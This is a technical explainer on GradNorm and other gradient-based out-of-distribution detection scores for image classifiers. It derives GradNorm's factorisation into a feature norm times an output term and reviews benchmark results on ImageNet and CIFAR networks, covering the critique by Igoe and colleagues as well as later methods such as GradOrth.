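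The name GradNorm can refer to a different method in a software library, so it helps to check before using the score. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnorm*, the class GradNorm is a version of Lee and AlRegib's method. It sums the squared gradients over all layers instead of training a detector, and a higher value means OOD. Huang and colleagues' score is called GradNormKL and is in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gradnormkl*.

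### Deriving the closed form

The KL divergence between the uniform distribution u and the softmax output p is

KL(u ‖ p) = Σ_j (1/C) · log((1/C) / p_j) = −log C − (1/C) Σ_j log p_j

At temperature T, the logarithm of a softmax probability is

log p_j = f_j/T − log Σ_k exp(f_k/T)

Substituting this into the divergence gives

KL(u ‖ p) = −log C − (1/(C·T)) Σ_j f_j + log Σ_k exp(f_k/T)

At T = 1, this is the energy score minus the mean logit and a constant. The divergence is therefore a score by itself, computed from only the logits.

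The next step is to differentiate with respect to one logit, f_j. The sum of the logits contributes −1/(C·T). The derivative of the last term is exp(f_j/T) divided by T times the sum of the exponentials, which is p_j/T. Together they give

∂KL/∂f_j = (p_j − 1/C) / T

Write W_ij for the last-layer weight that connects feature i with class j. The logit f_j is the sum of W_ij · h_i over all features plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to W_ij is h_i. By the chain rule,

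∂KL/∂W_ij = h_i · (p_j − 1/C) / T

Every entry of the gradient is one number from the features times one number from the output. The sum of the absolute values therefore splits into two factors:

GradNorm(x) = Σ_i Σ_j |h_i| · |p_j − 1/C| / T = (1/T) · (Σ_i |h_i|) · (Σ_j |1/C − p_j|)

The first sum is the feature norm, and the second is the output term. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient has about two million entries (2,048 × 1,000), but 2,048 features and 1,000 probabilities determine all of them. A forward pass produces both, so computing GradNorm requires no backpropagation. Igoe, Chung and colleagues later used this fact in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) to argue that the gradients are not essential.

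### GradNorm on the three inputs

The output term for input A is |1/3 − 0.9972| + |1/3 − 0.0025| + |1/3 − 0.0003|, or 1.328. Input B has the same probabilities, so its output term is also 1.328.

| Input | Feature norm | Output term | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | 12 | 1.328 | 15.93 |
| B, OOD image | 10 | 1.328 | 13.28 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | 11 | 0.664 | 7.30 |

GradNorm scores A higher than B because B lacks the shared feature h0 and so has a smaller feature norm. But it gives C, the ambiguous ID image, the lowest score, so any threshold that flags B as OOD also flags C.

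With three classes, ambiguity lowers the output term sharply. The term equals twice the total amount by which probabilities exceed 1/C, which is only 0.001 with 1,000 classes. Suppose a 1,000-class network assigned its three most likely classes the probabilities from the three-class example and almost zero to the rest. The output term would be 1.995 for A and B and 1.994 for C. GradNorm would then be 23.94 for A, 21.93 for C and 19.95 for B, so a threshold of 21 would classify all three correctly.

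On ImageNet, the output term stays close to its maximum when the network splits its probability among a few similar classes. It drops clearly only when much of the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of classes. Among images with fairly concentrated outputs, the ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the feature norm.

### Should unfamiliar images have larger gradients or smaller ones?

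Lee and AlRegib expect larger gradients on OOD images, while Huang and colleagues expect smaller ones. Igoe and colleagues point out this conflict and describe both methods as using a uniform target. However, Lee and AlRegib's formula uses an all-ones target and a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, and this difference can reverse whether OOD images produce larger or smaller gradients.

The table shows the size of the last layer's weight gradient for the three inputs under each choice of target and loss. The first two numeric columns are sums of absolute values, and the last is a sum of squares, as in Lee and AlRegib's method.

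| Input | Uniform target, softmax | Predicted class, softmax | All ones, sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | 15.93 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| B, OOD image | 13.28 | 0.06 | 2.00 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | 7.30 | 7.36 | below 0.01 |

A gradient is small when the output is already close to the target. GradNorm uses a uniform target, so its score is small for an undecided output and large for a confident one. When the target is the predicted class, a confident output gives a small gradient. When the target is all ones and the outputs are sigmoids, the gradient is small if every logit is high. Input B has the lowest logits, so it gets by far the largest gradient with this target, as Lee and AlRegib would expect.

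The loss matters as much as the target here. Combining the all-ones target with the softmax loss would give the gradient (C·p_c − 1) · h for class c, which is C times GradNorm's. The last-layer gradient would then rank images in the same order as GradNorm, with larger values for ID images.

The all-ones target succeeds on B because B's logits are low overall, and such cases should be rare in networks whose mean logit hardly varies. In a ten-class network with a mean logit of zero, a confidently recognised image might have one logit of 9 and nine of −1, and an unfamiliar one might have ten logits of 0. The squared differences between the sigmoids and the target add up to 4.81 for the familiar image and 2.50 for the unfamiliar one. Larger features would widen the gap. In such a network the last layer contradicts Lee and AlRegib's expectation, so the expectation has to depend on the earlier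 layers, for which there is no comparably simple formula.

Their detector learns from examples which gradient sizes go with OOD images, so it does not depend on the expectation being right. The choice of target also makes little difference. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Lee and colleagues measured an AUROC of 99.90% with the all-ones target, 99.84% with the predicted class as the target, and 99.85% when they backpropagated the largest logit without a target.

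GradNorm always treats larger gradients as a sign of in-distribution data, so it fails when OOD images produce the larger gradients. Lee and colleagues tested it on two networks trained on SVHN, using six OOD sets. AUROC was between 97% and 99% on a ResNet but between 37% and 43% on a DenseNet. A value below 50% means that OOD images usually had the larger gradients. The closed form allows this because it does not guarantee smaller features or less confident outputs for OOD images.

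The same dependence on the target appears in a related task, predicting a classifier's accuracy on a whole unlabelled dataset. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) use the predicted class as the target when its probability is above 0.5 and a random class otherwise. With these targets, larger gradients go with lower accuracy. They note that it is unclear why OOD data have smaller gradients under GradNorm. The closed form narrows the question to why OOD images have smaller features or flatter outputs. Pearce and colleagues and Kang and colleagues had already partly explained this without using gradients.

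Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, classify every pixel of a street scene. One version of their score uses a uniform target, as GradNorm does, yet they expect large gradients on unfamiliar objects, which seems to complicate this account. Their score behaves differently from GradNorm because their formula has p_c · (C − 1)/C where the standard derivative of the softmax loss has p_c − 1/C. Their version does not vanish for a uniform output, and with a norm exponent below 1, such as the 0.3 they mention, it grows as the probability spreads over more classes.

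### The original results

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on an ImageNet-trained ResNetv2-101 from Google's BiT family. The table shows FPR95 for each OOD set.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 63.69% | 64.91% | 96.34% | 50.03% |
| SUN | 79.98% | 65.33% | 88.43% | 46.48% |
| Places | 81.44% | 73.02% | 89.75% | 60.86% |
| Textures | 82.73% | 80.87% | 52.23% | 61.42% |
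| Average | 76.96% | 71.03% | 81.69% | 54.70% |

GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16 points below that of energy, the next-best score, but a detector with this FPR95 still accepts more than half of the OOD images. The average AUROC was 86.31% for GradNorm, 82.74% for energy and 79.29% for MSP. On Textures, Mahalanobis had a lower FPR95 than GradNorm, but its AUROC was 9 points lower.

The Places figure needs particular care because the images in that set often contain ImageNet objects, so even a flawless detector would accept about 57% of them. GradNorm accepted 60.86%, but it is unlikely to be nearly flawless on Places because it accepts half of the plants in iNaturalist. It probably rejects many Places scenes that do contain a known object, which the test counts as successes.

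Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on DenseNet-121, another ImageNet network, and on small ResNet-20 networks trained on the CIFAR datasets. Each cell gives average FPR95, then average AUROC, in per cent.

| Training data and network | MSP | ODIN | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 64.47 / 82.11 | 53.18 / 87.04 | 51.29 / 87.30 | 41.00 / 88.07 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 60.53 / 89.59 | 39.12 / 92.46 | 39.70 / 92.59 | 28.39 / 93.12 |
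| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 82.72 / 71.92 | 73.36 / 75.30 | 70.57 / 78.01 | 56.10 / 81.72 |

GradNorm lowered FPR95 by more than 10 points relative to the energy score in all three cases. AUROC rose by less than a point on DenseNet-121 and CIFAR-10, which suggests that GradNorm mainly helped with the lowest-scoring ID images, the ones that set the threshold.

The CIFAR averages also don't show that GradNorm did worse than energy on scenes from Places365 for both networks. Its FPR95 there was 57.85% for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 46.48% for energy. For the CIFAR-100 network, its FPR95 was 88.74%, compared with 82.55% for energy, and its AUROC was 7 points lower. GradNorm's gains in the averages came from house numbers, textures and cropped LSUN scenes, where its FPR95 was as low as 0.23% for CIFAR-10 and 1.12% for CIFAR-100.

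The two groups' results on images of house numbers are hard to reconcile. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 96.66% for GradNorm on ResNet-20, while Lee and colleagues measured 59.43% on ResNet-18. The networks differ in size and training, and GradNorm appears to be sensitive to such differences.

### Which layer and which target

In their remaining experiments, Huang and colleagues varied one part of the method at a time. They used the four ImageNet OOD sets in every experiment, so the best settings were those that scored highest on the test data itself.

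To choose a layer, they first computed the gradient norm separately for each of the network's four blocks of layers and for its last layer.

| Weights used for the gradient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 73.52% | 74.34% | 71.73% | 65.07% | 69.35% | 54.70% |
| AUROC | 76.41% | 76.63% | 78.11% | 85.11% | 81.14% | 86.31% |

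The last layer's gradients give the best result and take the least computation. This fits poorly with the idea that gradients work by showing which features the network would still have to learn, because the earlier layers do most of the feature extraction and their gradients are the least useful here. However, this result does not directly test Lee and AlRegib's method, which uses a different target and loss.

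Replacing the uniform target with the predicted class reversed the direction of the difference between ID and OOD gradient norms, as expected from the formula, so Huang and colleagues also reversed the sign of the score. The scores of ID and OOD images still overlapped heavily. On SUN, FPR95 was 48.35 points higher than with the uniform target, at about 94.8%, which is close to the 95% expected from an uninformative score. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence for using information from all the classes. Another reason, based on the closed form, is that with this target, confidence makes an ID image's gradient smaller while its larger features make it bigger, so the two effects partly cancel.

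GradNorm did clearly better than using the KL divergence itself as a score, without taking a gradient. Up to a constant, the divergence equals energy minus the mean logit, so it contains no separate measure of the features.

### Norm, temperature and model size

GradNorm uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the L∞ norm keeps only the largest absolute value. Average FPR95 was 54.70% with L1, 76.83% with L2 and 83.56% with L∞. Huang and colleagues suggest that L1 works better because higher norms give too much weight to the largest entries.

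The factorisation holds for all these norms. With L∞, the score is the largest single feature times the largest difference between a probability and 1/C. For any confident output, that difference is MSP minus 1/C, so the output factor is essentially MSP and likewise penalises ambiguous images. L2 lies between L1 and L∞. If a 1,000-class network splits its probability evenly between two classes, the L2 output factor is about 29% lower than for a fully confident output, whereas the L1 factor is only 0.1% lower.

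Exponents below 1 did nearly as well as L1 on average, but the differences on individual datasets were large. An exponent of 0.8 gave an average FPR95 of 55.80%, about one point worse than L1. It lowered FPR95 from 61.42% to 33.40% on Textures but raised it from 50.03% to 66.25% on iNaturalist. The best exponent therefore depends on the OOD images, and L1 is a compromise for these four datasets.

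Temperature has a similar effect:

| Temperature T | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 70.95% | 74.74% |
| 0.5 | 66.97% | 78.29% |
| 1 | 54.70% | 86.31% |
| 2 | 55.19% | 86.13% |
| 4 | 63.06% | 81.62% |
| 1024 | 70.87% | 76.75% |

At a very low temperature, nearly all the probability goes to the class with the largest logit. The output term is then almost the same for every image, so GradNorm ranks images by the feature norm alone. This agrees with the measured values, in which the feature norm by itself has an FPR95 of 71.00% and an AUROC of 74.65%.

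Huang and colleagues attribute the decline at high temperature to the output term shrinking towards zero, but shrinking alone cannot change a ranking. A fuller explanation is that p_j − 1/C becomes approximately (f_j − f_mean)/(C·T), so the output term adds up how far all the logits lie from their mean. Hundreds of small differences among irrelevant classes then count as much as the few large ones. T = 2 is nearly as good as T = 1 on average and better on SUN and Places, so the default of T = 1 is reasonable but not special.

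GradNorm performed worse on larger networks when Huang and colleagues compared five BiT networks. They named each network by its number of layers and its width as a multiple of the standard version's.

| Network | 50x1 | 101x1 | 50x3 | 152x2 | 101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 56.91% | 55.84% | 61.74% | 61.76% | 66.20% |
| AUROC | 84.17% | 84.63% | 81.89% | 81.33% | 78.89% |

They attribute the decline to overparameterisation, meaning more weights than the task requires. Width seems to matter more than depth. Going from 50 to 101 layers at the standard width slightly improved the result, whereas tripling the width raised FPR95 by about 5 points with 50 layers and 10 with 101. Five networks provide only weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, it is a drawback for a post-hoc score, because users often download the largest network they can run.

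### Each factor alone

Huang and colleagues also split GradNorm into its two factors and used each as a score on the main ResNetv2-101.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature norm | 77.84% | 61.90% | 76.42% | 67.84% | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| Output term | 66.14% | 69.49% | 75.95% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| Product (GradNorm) | 50.03% | 46.48% | 60.86% | 61.42% | 54.70% | 86.31% |

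The product has a lower FPR95 than either factor on every OOD set, and its average is 16 points below that of the feature norm. The factors also fail on different images, with the output term doing better on plants and the feature norm on textures. An OOD image gets a high product only if it has both large features and a concentrated output, and fewer images have both. On this network, the feature norm alone matches the FPR95 of the energy score (71.00% against 71.03%), although its AUROC is 8 points lower.

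## Whether GradNorm's results come from gradients

Igoe and colleagues argue that GradNorm's success has little to do with gradients. Their argument has four steps:

1. In the last layer, the L1 norm of the gradient equals the feature norm times the output term. An ordinary forward pass provides both.
2. Other products of a feature measure and an output measure, with no gradient behind them, detect OOD images as well as GradNorm or better.
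3. Other scores derived from gradients can do much worse, so a gradient derivation is no guarantee of a good score.
4. GradNorm's advantage over older scores therefore comes from combining features with outputs.

The derivation in the previous section proves step 1. But the gradient might still yield an especially good product, and only experiments can rule that out.

The output term is twice the total variation distance between the softmax output and the uniform distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. For input A, the largest difference is for class 1, whose probability is 0.997 under the softmax and 0.333 under the uniform distribution. The distance is 0.664, half of A's output term of 1.328.

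### ExGrad, a gradient score with conflicting factors

GradNorm can be computed as an average over labels. Treat each class in turn as the correct label, compute the gradient of its log probability, average the C gradients with equal weights, and take the norm of the result. Igoe and colleagues made two changes to this recipe. Their score, ExGrad, takes the norm of each gradient before averaging, and weights each label by the probability the classifier gives it:

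ExGrad(x) = Σ_k p_k · ‖∇ log p_k‖_1

In the last layer this also splits into two factors. When the label is k, the derivative with respect to the weight W_ij is h_i · (1 − p_k) if j = k and −h_i · p_j otherwise. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p_k, so the absolute values sum to 2(1 − p_k) · ‖h‖_1. Averaging over the labels gives, at T = 1,

ExGrad(x) = 2 · ‖h‖_1 · Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

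The sum is the probability that two labels drawn independently from the softmax output differ. It is close to 0 for a confident output and reaches 1 − 1/C for a uniform one. On ID data, the feature norm tends to be large, which raises the product of the two factors, while the sum tends to be small, which lowers it.

ExGrad is 0.13 for A, 0.11 for B and 10.77 for C. A high value is supposed to indicate an OOD input, because the sum usually varies far more than the feature norm. But A and B have the same softmax output, so only the feature norm separates them, and it makes the OOD input B look slightly more in-distribution than A.

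### On small datasets, the output term does better alone

Igoe and colleagues took classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 photographs, and tested each one with the other two datasets as OOD data. One of their gradient variants averages the norms over all labels with equal weight. By the derivation above, its last-layer version equals 2(1 − 1/C) · ‖h‖_1, so it gives the same results as the feature norm alone. The table shows AUROC.

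| ID data | OOD data | Feature norm | Output term | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 93.9% | 99.0% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 88.6% | 92.8% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.5% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 60.6% | 81.1% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 81.7% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
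| Average | | 85.0% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 92.5% |

The output term has the highest average of any score in the experiment and beats GradNorm on five of the six pairs. Plain MSP averages nearly the same, at 93.2%. These results count against any special role for gradients, but they do not support the claim that the benefit comes from combining features with outputs. GradNorm never beats the better of its two factors here, and multiplying by the feature norm mostly made detection worse on these networks.

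The results also vary widely around the averages. GradNorm is nearly 5 points ahead of the output term when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN the OOD data, and nearly 8 points behind for digits against CIFAR-10. Three networks are too few to say which result is typical.

### On ImageNet, energy can replace the output term

The evidence for combining features with outputs comes from experiments on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues multiplied the feature norm by several output scores, including energy, using the same ResNetv2-101 and four OOD sets as Huang and colleagues. The table again shows AUROC.

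| OOD images | Output term | GradNorm | Energy | Feature norm × energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 88.5% | 90.4% | 88.5% | 91.7% |
| SUN | 83.0% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 91.0% |
| Places | 78.9% | 84.9% | 81.3% | 87.2% |
| Textures | 76.1% | 81.1% | 75.8% | 81.7% |
| Average | 81.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 87.9% |

Feature norm times energy beats GradNorm on all four sets, but this is weak evidence that the product is a better score. The average margin is only 1.5 points on a single network, and it is largest on Places, where more than half of the images contain an ImageNet object. Still, the argument against gradients only requires the product to match GradNorm, and the results comfortably support that. Multiplying by the feature norm also raised MSP's average from 79.2% to 82.1%, so the benefit is not limited to one output score.

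ExGrad averaged 69.4% on the same images, although its output factor alone, with the sign reversed, reached 79.9%. On this network ID images tend to have larger features, but larger features make an image less familiar by ExGrad's score. GradNorm and ExGrad are both built from the gradients of the same log probabilities, yet their averages differ by 17 points because GradNorm's factors both tend to be larger for ID images, while ExGrad's tend to differ in opposite directions.

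Igoe and colleagues also multiplied the feature norm by 1 − Σ p_k(1 − p_k), which is high for confident outputs and so should have removed the conflict. The average AUROC was 74.8%, lower than without the feature norm, and they could not explain why. The four AUROCs in that average are all within half a point of those Huang and colleagues measured for the feature norm alone. The output factor therefore seems to have been almost constant in the actual calculation, although by the published formula it should vary widely between images.

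In the small three-class classifier, feature norm times energy handles A, B and C correctly. The table adds input D, which has the same logits as A but different features.

| Input | Feature norm | Energy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | 12 | 10.00 | 120 |
| B, OOD image | 10 | 8.00 | 80 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | 11 | 10.41 | 114 |
| D | 16 | 10.00 | 160 |

A threshold of 100 accepts A and C and flags B. GradNorm could not make this separation with three classes because its output term falls sharply for ambiguous images. But D gets the highest score, so if D's unusually large features mean that it is OOD, this product makes the same error as GradNorm.

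The product also makes sense only when the energy score is positive, because otherwise a larger feature norm would lower the product. This is not a problem in networks whose mean logit is close to zero, because their energy score is at least about log C, or 6.9 for ImageNet. In other networks, adding a constant to every logit would leave the predictions unchanged but could change how the product ranks inputs.

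Igoe and colleagues then combined twelve norms of the feature vector with each of four output scores. The best of these 48 combinations used energy and a norm with an exponent of 0.3, and reached 91.7%. They chose it by its results on the test images, which they acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. The 87.9% for the ordinary L1 norm is the better figure to compare with GradNorm's.

### Do gradients reveal missing features?

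Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients on unfamiliar images because the network would have to learn new features for them. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis and object that learning a single test image with an artificial label is too easy to require new features. The network only has to change its output for that one image, without learning any general relation between images and classes.

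They therefore designed a score called BatchGrad, which adds one labelled training image from each class to the loss. To do well on this loss, the network would have to learn the test image while still classifying the training images correctly. For each possible label of the test image, BatchGrad computes the L1 norm of the gradient of the combined loss, then averages the norms, weighted by the predicted probabilities. If gradients reveal a need for new features, the gradient over all layers should detect OOD images better than the last layer's gradient, because the earlier layers extract the features.

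On the six pairs of small datasets, average AUROC was 78.7% with all layers and 92.5% with the last layer. Igoe and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis does not explain the performance of gradient scores. The results for each pair make the evidence look weaker:

| ID data | OOD data | All layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 94.7% | 92.2% |
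| MNIST | SVHN | 97.4% | 97.5% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 50.5% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 50.2% | 92.1% |

On the first four pairs, both versions average 92.8%. The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version performs at chance. Perhaps the gradients of the ten training images, which are the same for every test image, were so large in that network that the test image's contribution was negligible. Whatever the cause, a failure on one network does not show that earlier layers contain less information in general.

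The hypothesis still predicts a clear advantage for the earlier layers, and the experiment found none. This is evidence against the hypothesis, at least for scores that reduce the gradient to its total size. Lee and AlRegib's own method is harder to judge from this test because it uses a different loss and a trained detector that receives a separate gradient size for each layer.

### How far the argument reaches

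The last-layer identity also applies to scores other than GradNorm. For any loss computed from the logits, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights has entries h_i · e_j, where h_i is the i-th feature and e_j is the rate at which the loss changes with logit j. Any score computed from this gradient, including one that uses its direction, therefore depends only on the features, the logits and any label the loss requires.

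The gradient of an earlier fully connected layer similarly consists of products a_i · d_j, where a_i is an input to that layer and d_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the layer's j-th output. Its L1 norm is again the product of two sums. But d_j depends on the later weights and on which ReLUs are active, and h and the softmax probabilities do not determine it. In a convolutional layer, one weight acts at many positions in the image, and its contributions from those positions can cancel, so the L1 norm no longer factors into two sums.

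The activations from the forward pass and the network's weights determine every gradient, so in one sense gradients contain nothing new. In practice, a gradient is useful if it summarises those activations in a way that would be hard to find otherwise. Last-layer gradients clearly do not do this. For earlier layers, the available evidence covers only a few particular norms, and Igoe and colleagues accept that gradients may contain useful information. Methods that use deeper gradients in other ways have to be judged on their own results.

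### Why familiar images tend to have larger features

If GradNorm's advantage on ImageNet depends on the feature norm, the next thing to explain is why that norm separates ID from OOD images at all. Part of the answer lies in the training loss. Suppose that all of an image's features grow by the same small percentage. Ignoring the constants b_c, the logits grow by that percentage too, and the loss −log p_y changes in proportion to

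Σ_c p_c · f_c − f_y

This is the probability-weighted average logit minus the logit of the correct class. It is negative whenever the correct class has the largest logit (unless all the logits are equal), so larger features reduce the loss of every correctly classified training image. For input C, the value is −0.42 if class 1 is correct and +1.58 if class 3 is correct. In the second case, smaller features would reduce the loss.

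*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) tracked the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier during training, with some classes held out as unknown. Feature norms grew for both known and unknown classes, but substantially more for the known ones, while images with uncertain predictions kept smaller norms. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* describes the same idea geometrically. Late in training, the average features of the classes spread out into a symmetric arrangement, which requires them to have a certain length.

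Pressure towards large features cannot be the full explanation. Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network with weight decay strong enough to shrink feature norms overall, and ID images still had larger norms than OOD images. They propose that the feature norm is the largest logit of a second classifier hidden in the network. They construct this classifier in the last layer by replacing every positive weight with +1 and every other weight with −1. The hidden logit of a class is the sum of the features whose original weights for that class are positive, minus the sum of the other features.

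When the features are non-negative, a hidden logit can never exceed the L1 norm, and it falls short by twice the sum of the features that do not support the class. If training switches those features off, the largest hidden logit and the feature norm become equal. In the three-class example they are still some way apart:

| Input | Feature norm | Largest hidden logit |
|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | 12 | 8 |
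| B, OOD image | 10 | 6 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | 11 | 9 |
| D | 16 | 4 |

D has the largest feature norm but the smallest hidden logit, because much of its norm comes from features that do not support its predicted class. When Park and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest hidden logit also did better than the feature norm, with an average AUROC of 94.2% versus 92.4%.

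The theory links the feature norm to confidence, but it shows that OOD images have small norms only if we also assume that the hidden classifier has low confidence on them. The theory does not explain why a classifier should be less confident on unfamiliar images. Kang and colleagues partly answered this old question by tracing how the signal from such images weakens from layer to layer.

Park and colleagues also found that the effect does not require meaningful classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the real labels, with random binary labels, with a separate label for every image, and with one label for all images. The feature norm separated OOD images from the training images in every case except the single label, which gave the network nothing to distinguish. With random labels, the norm did not separate new CIFAR-10 images from OOD images. It did with the real labels, and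 also when each image had its own label and the network was trained on many altered copies of it. Learning to tell any images apart raises the norms of the training images, but the norms of new ID images rise only if images with the same label have something in common.

### When the feature norm fails

The norm adds up all activations, regardless of feature. An image that lacks familiar features gets a low norm, but an image like D, which activates many features in an unusual combination, gets a high one. *COSTARR* (2025) discusses a similar weakness of logit scores, known as the familiarity hypothesis. These scores reject an unknown input when familiar features are missing, but miss it when unexpected features are present. The paper recommends also using the features before the last layer weights them, for example by comparing them with the average features of a class. This comparison can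 show that D's features are unusual, which their sum can't.

Real OOD images can have large norms too. *Mahalanobis++* plots norms for a range of ImageNet networks. Images from NINCO, the OOD set checked by eye for ImageNet objects, often have larger norms than ImageNet images, while noise images tend to have smaller ones. *Mahalanobis++* concludes that the pattern Park and colleagues describe does not hold generally, and attributes their results mostly to simple networks and very long training. The choice of test images probably matters too, since NINCO is a near-OOD set and many older sets are easier. These norms are Euclidean, whereas GradNorm uses the L1 norm, so the comparison is not exact.

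In most of the networks examined, norms also varied strongly between ID classes, so a single threshold would reject many images from the classes with small norms. In one Vision Transformer, norms hardly varied, which gives a norm-based score little basis for separating ID from OOD images.

The layer and the architecture make a large difference. The table shows Park and colleagues' measurements of average AUROC for ImageNet networks on the four usual OOD sets. A projection head is a small extra network on top of the main one. NAN, their alternative to the plain norm, divides the L1 norm by the number of non-zero features.

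| Network and layer | L1 norm | NAN |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pooled features | 87.1% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-50, hidden layer of a projection head | 58.0% | 92.3% |
| Vision Transformer, hidden layer of an added head | 63.8% | 85.6% |

The plain norm's performance ranges from fairly good to barely better than chance. NAN helps where ID images have fewer active features than OOD images, because it gives higher scores to feature vectors with few active features. The exponent of 0.3 that worked best for Igoe and colleagues has the opposite effect. If two feature vectors have the same L1 norm, it gives the higher score to the one with more active features. Whether many active features suggest that an image is ID or OOD seems to depend on the network.

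Park and colleagues added a head to the Vision Transformer because its original output comes from a LayerNorm layer, which can remove the information in the norm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so every vector with d entries has practically the same Euclidean length, √d, before the layer applies its learned scaling. The L1 norm can then vary only with how evenly that length is spread over the entries.

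Papers also disagree on the best layer. Park and colleagues got better detection from deeper layers, whereas *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* finds that an earlier block can work better than the last. Its method chooses the block by comparing norms on ID images with norms on artificial OOD images made from the ID images, so it needs no real OOD data.

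Training can widen the difference in feature norm between ID and OOD images. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) reported that unknown characters often had smaller feature norms than known digits, and proposed a loss that increases the difference. It pushes the features of a set of background images towards zero and the norms of known classes' features above a minimum. *T2FNorm* (2023) rescales all features to a fixed norm during training but uses the unscaled features for detection. In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, the average norm was between 0.9 and 1 for ID images and about 0.15 for OOD images.

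Pushing norms down directly can make a network worse at classifying known classes that look like unknown ones. In an experiment with digits, *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) found that such training also pulled the features of 1 and 9 towards zero, because they resembled the unknown examples. The network then classified those two digits poorly. These methods also require retraining, so someone who has only downloaded a finished network can't use them. Before relying on GradNorm or feature norm times energy, that person would need to check that ID images have larger norms than OOD images in the layer the score uses. Even then, if the norm separates ID from OOD images less well than the output score does, multiplying the two can do worse than the output score alone, as it did for the digit classifier.

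## Later scores that use gradients differently

GradNorm reduces the last layer's gradient to its total size, which discards the gradient's direction and everything from earlier layers. Later methods keep more of this information, and several compare a gradient's direction with the directions common on ID data. Another differentiates with respect to activations instead of weights, and another uses a gradient to choose which features to change before scoring. Igoe and colleagues' critique suggests checking whether each score can be computed with only a forward pass, and whether it beats a score that uses only features and the same ID data.

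### GradOrth: the part of the gradient inside an ID subspace

Behpour, Doan and colleagues (2023), in *GradOrth*, stay with the last layer but keep only the part of its gradient that lies along directions typical of ID data:

1. Run a small random sample of ID images through the network and collect their feature vectors. For ImageNet the sample is 10 images per class.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these vectors, and keep enough of them to account for 97% of the total squared length.
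3. For a test image, compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the last layer's weights.
4. Project the gradient onto the saved directions and take the L2 norm. A higher value means more likely ID.

The last-layer gradient has entries h_i · e_j, where e_j is the loss's derivative with respect to logit j. The projection affects only the features, so the score again splits into two factors:

GradOrth(x) = ‖e‖_2 · ‖P h‖_2

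P h is the part of the feature vector inside the ID subspace. With GradNorm's loss, e_j is p_j − 1/C, so the score can be computed from a forward pass alone. GradOrth is then GradNorm with L2 norms and with the part of the features outside the ID subspace removed.

In the small three-class classifier, suppose the ID subspace leaves out only the direction that does not affect the logits, as in the ViM example. The table uses GradNorm's loss.

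| Input | Length of h (L2) | Length inside the subspace | Share inside | GradOrth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear ID image | 8.49 | 7.48 | 0.88 | 6.08 |
| B, OOD image | 8.25 | 6.56 | 0.80 | 5.33 |
| C, ambiguous ID image | 8.31 | 7.92 | 0.95 | 3.33 |
| D | 10.95 | 7.48 | 0.68 | 6.08 |

The projection removes the advantage that D's larger features gave it under GradNorm, and A and D now tie. However, GradOrth ignores the unusual part of D rather than penalising it. Scoring images by the share of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace would penalise it, and a threshold of 0.85 would accept A and C and flag B and D. Behpour and colleagues illustrate their method with the angle between the gradient and the subspace, which corresponds to this share, but their score is the projected length.

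On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the four usual OOD sets, GradOrth had an average FPR95 of 18.57% and an AUROC of 96.31%. GradNorm's FPR95 was 40.29%. ASH-B, which removes most of the activations before computing the energy score, was second best at 22.73%. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, GradOrth's FPR95 was 33.35%, compared with 41.40% for the best version of ASH.

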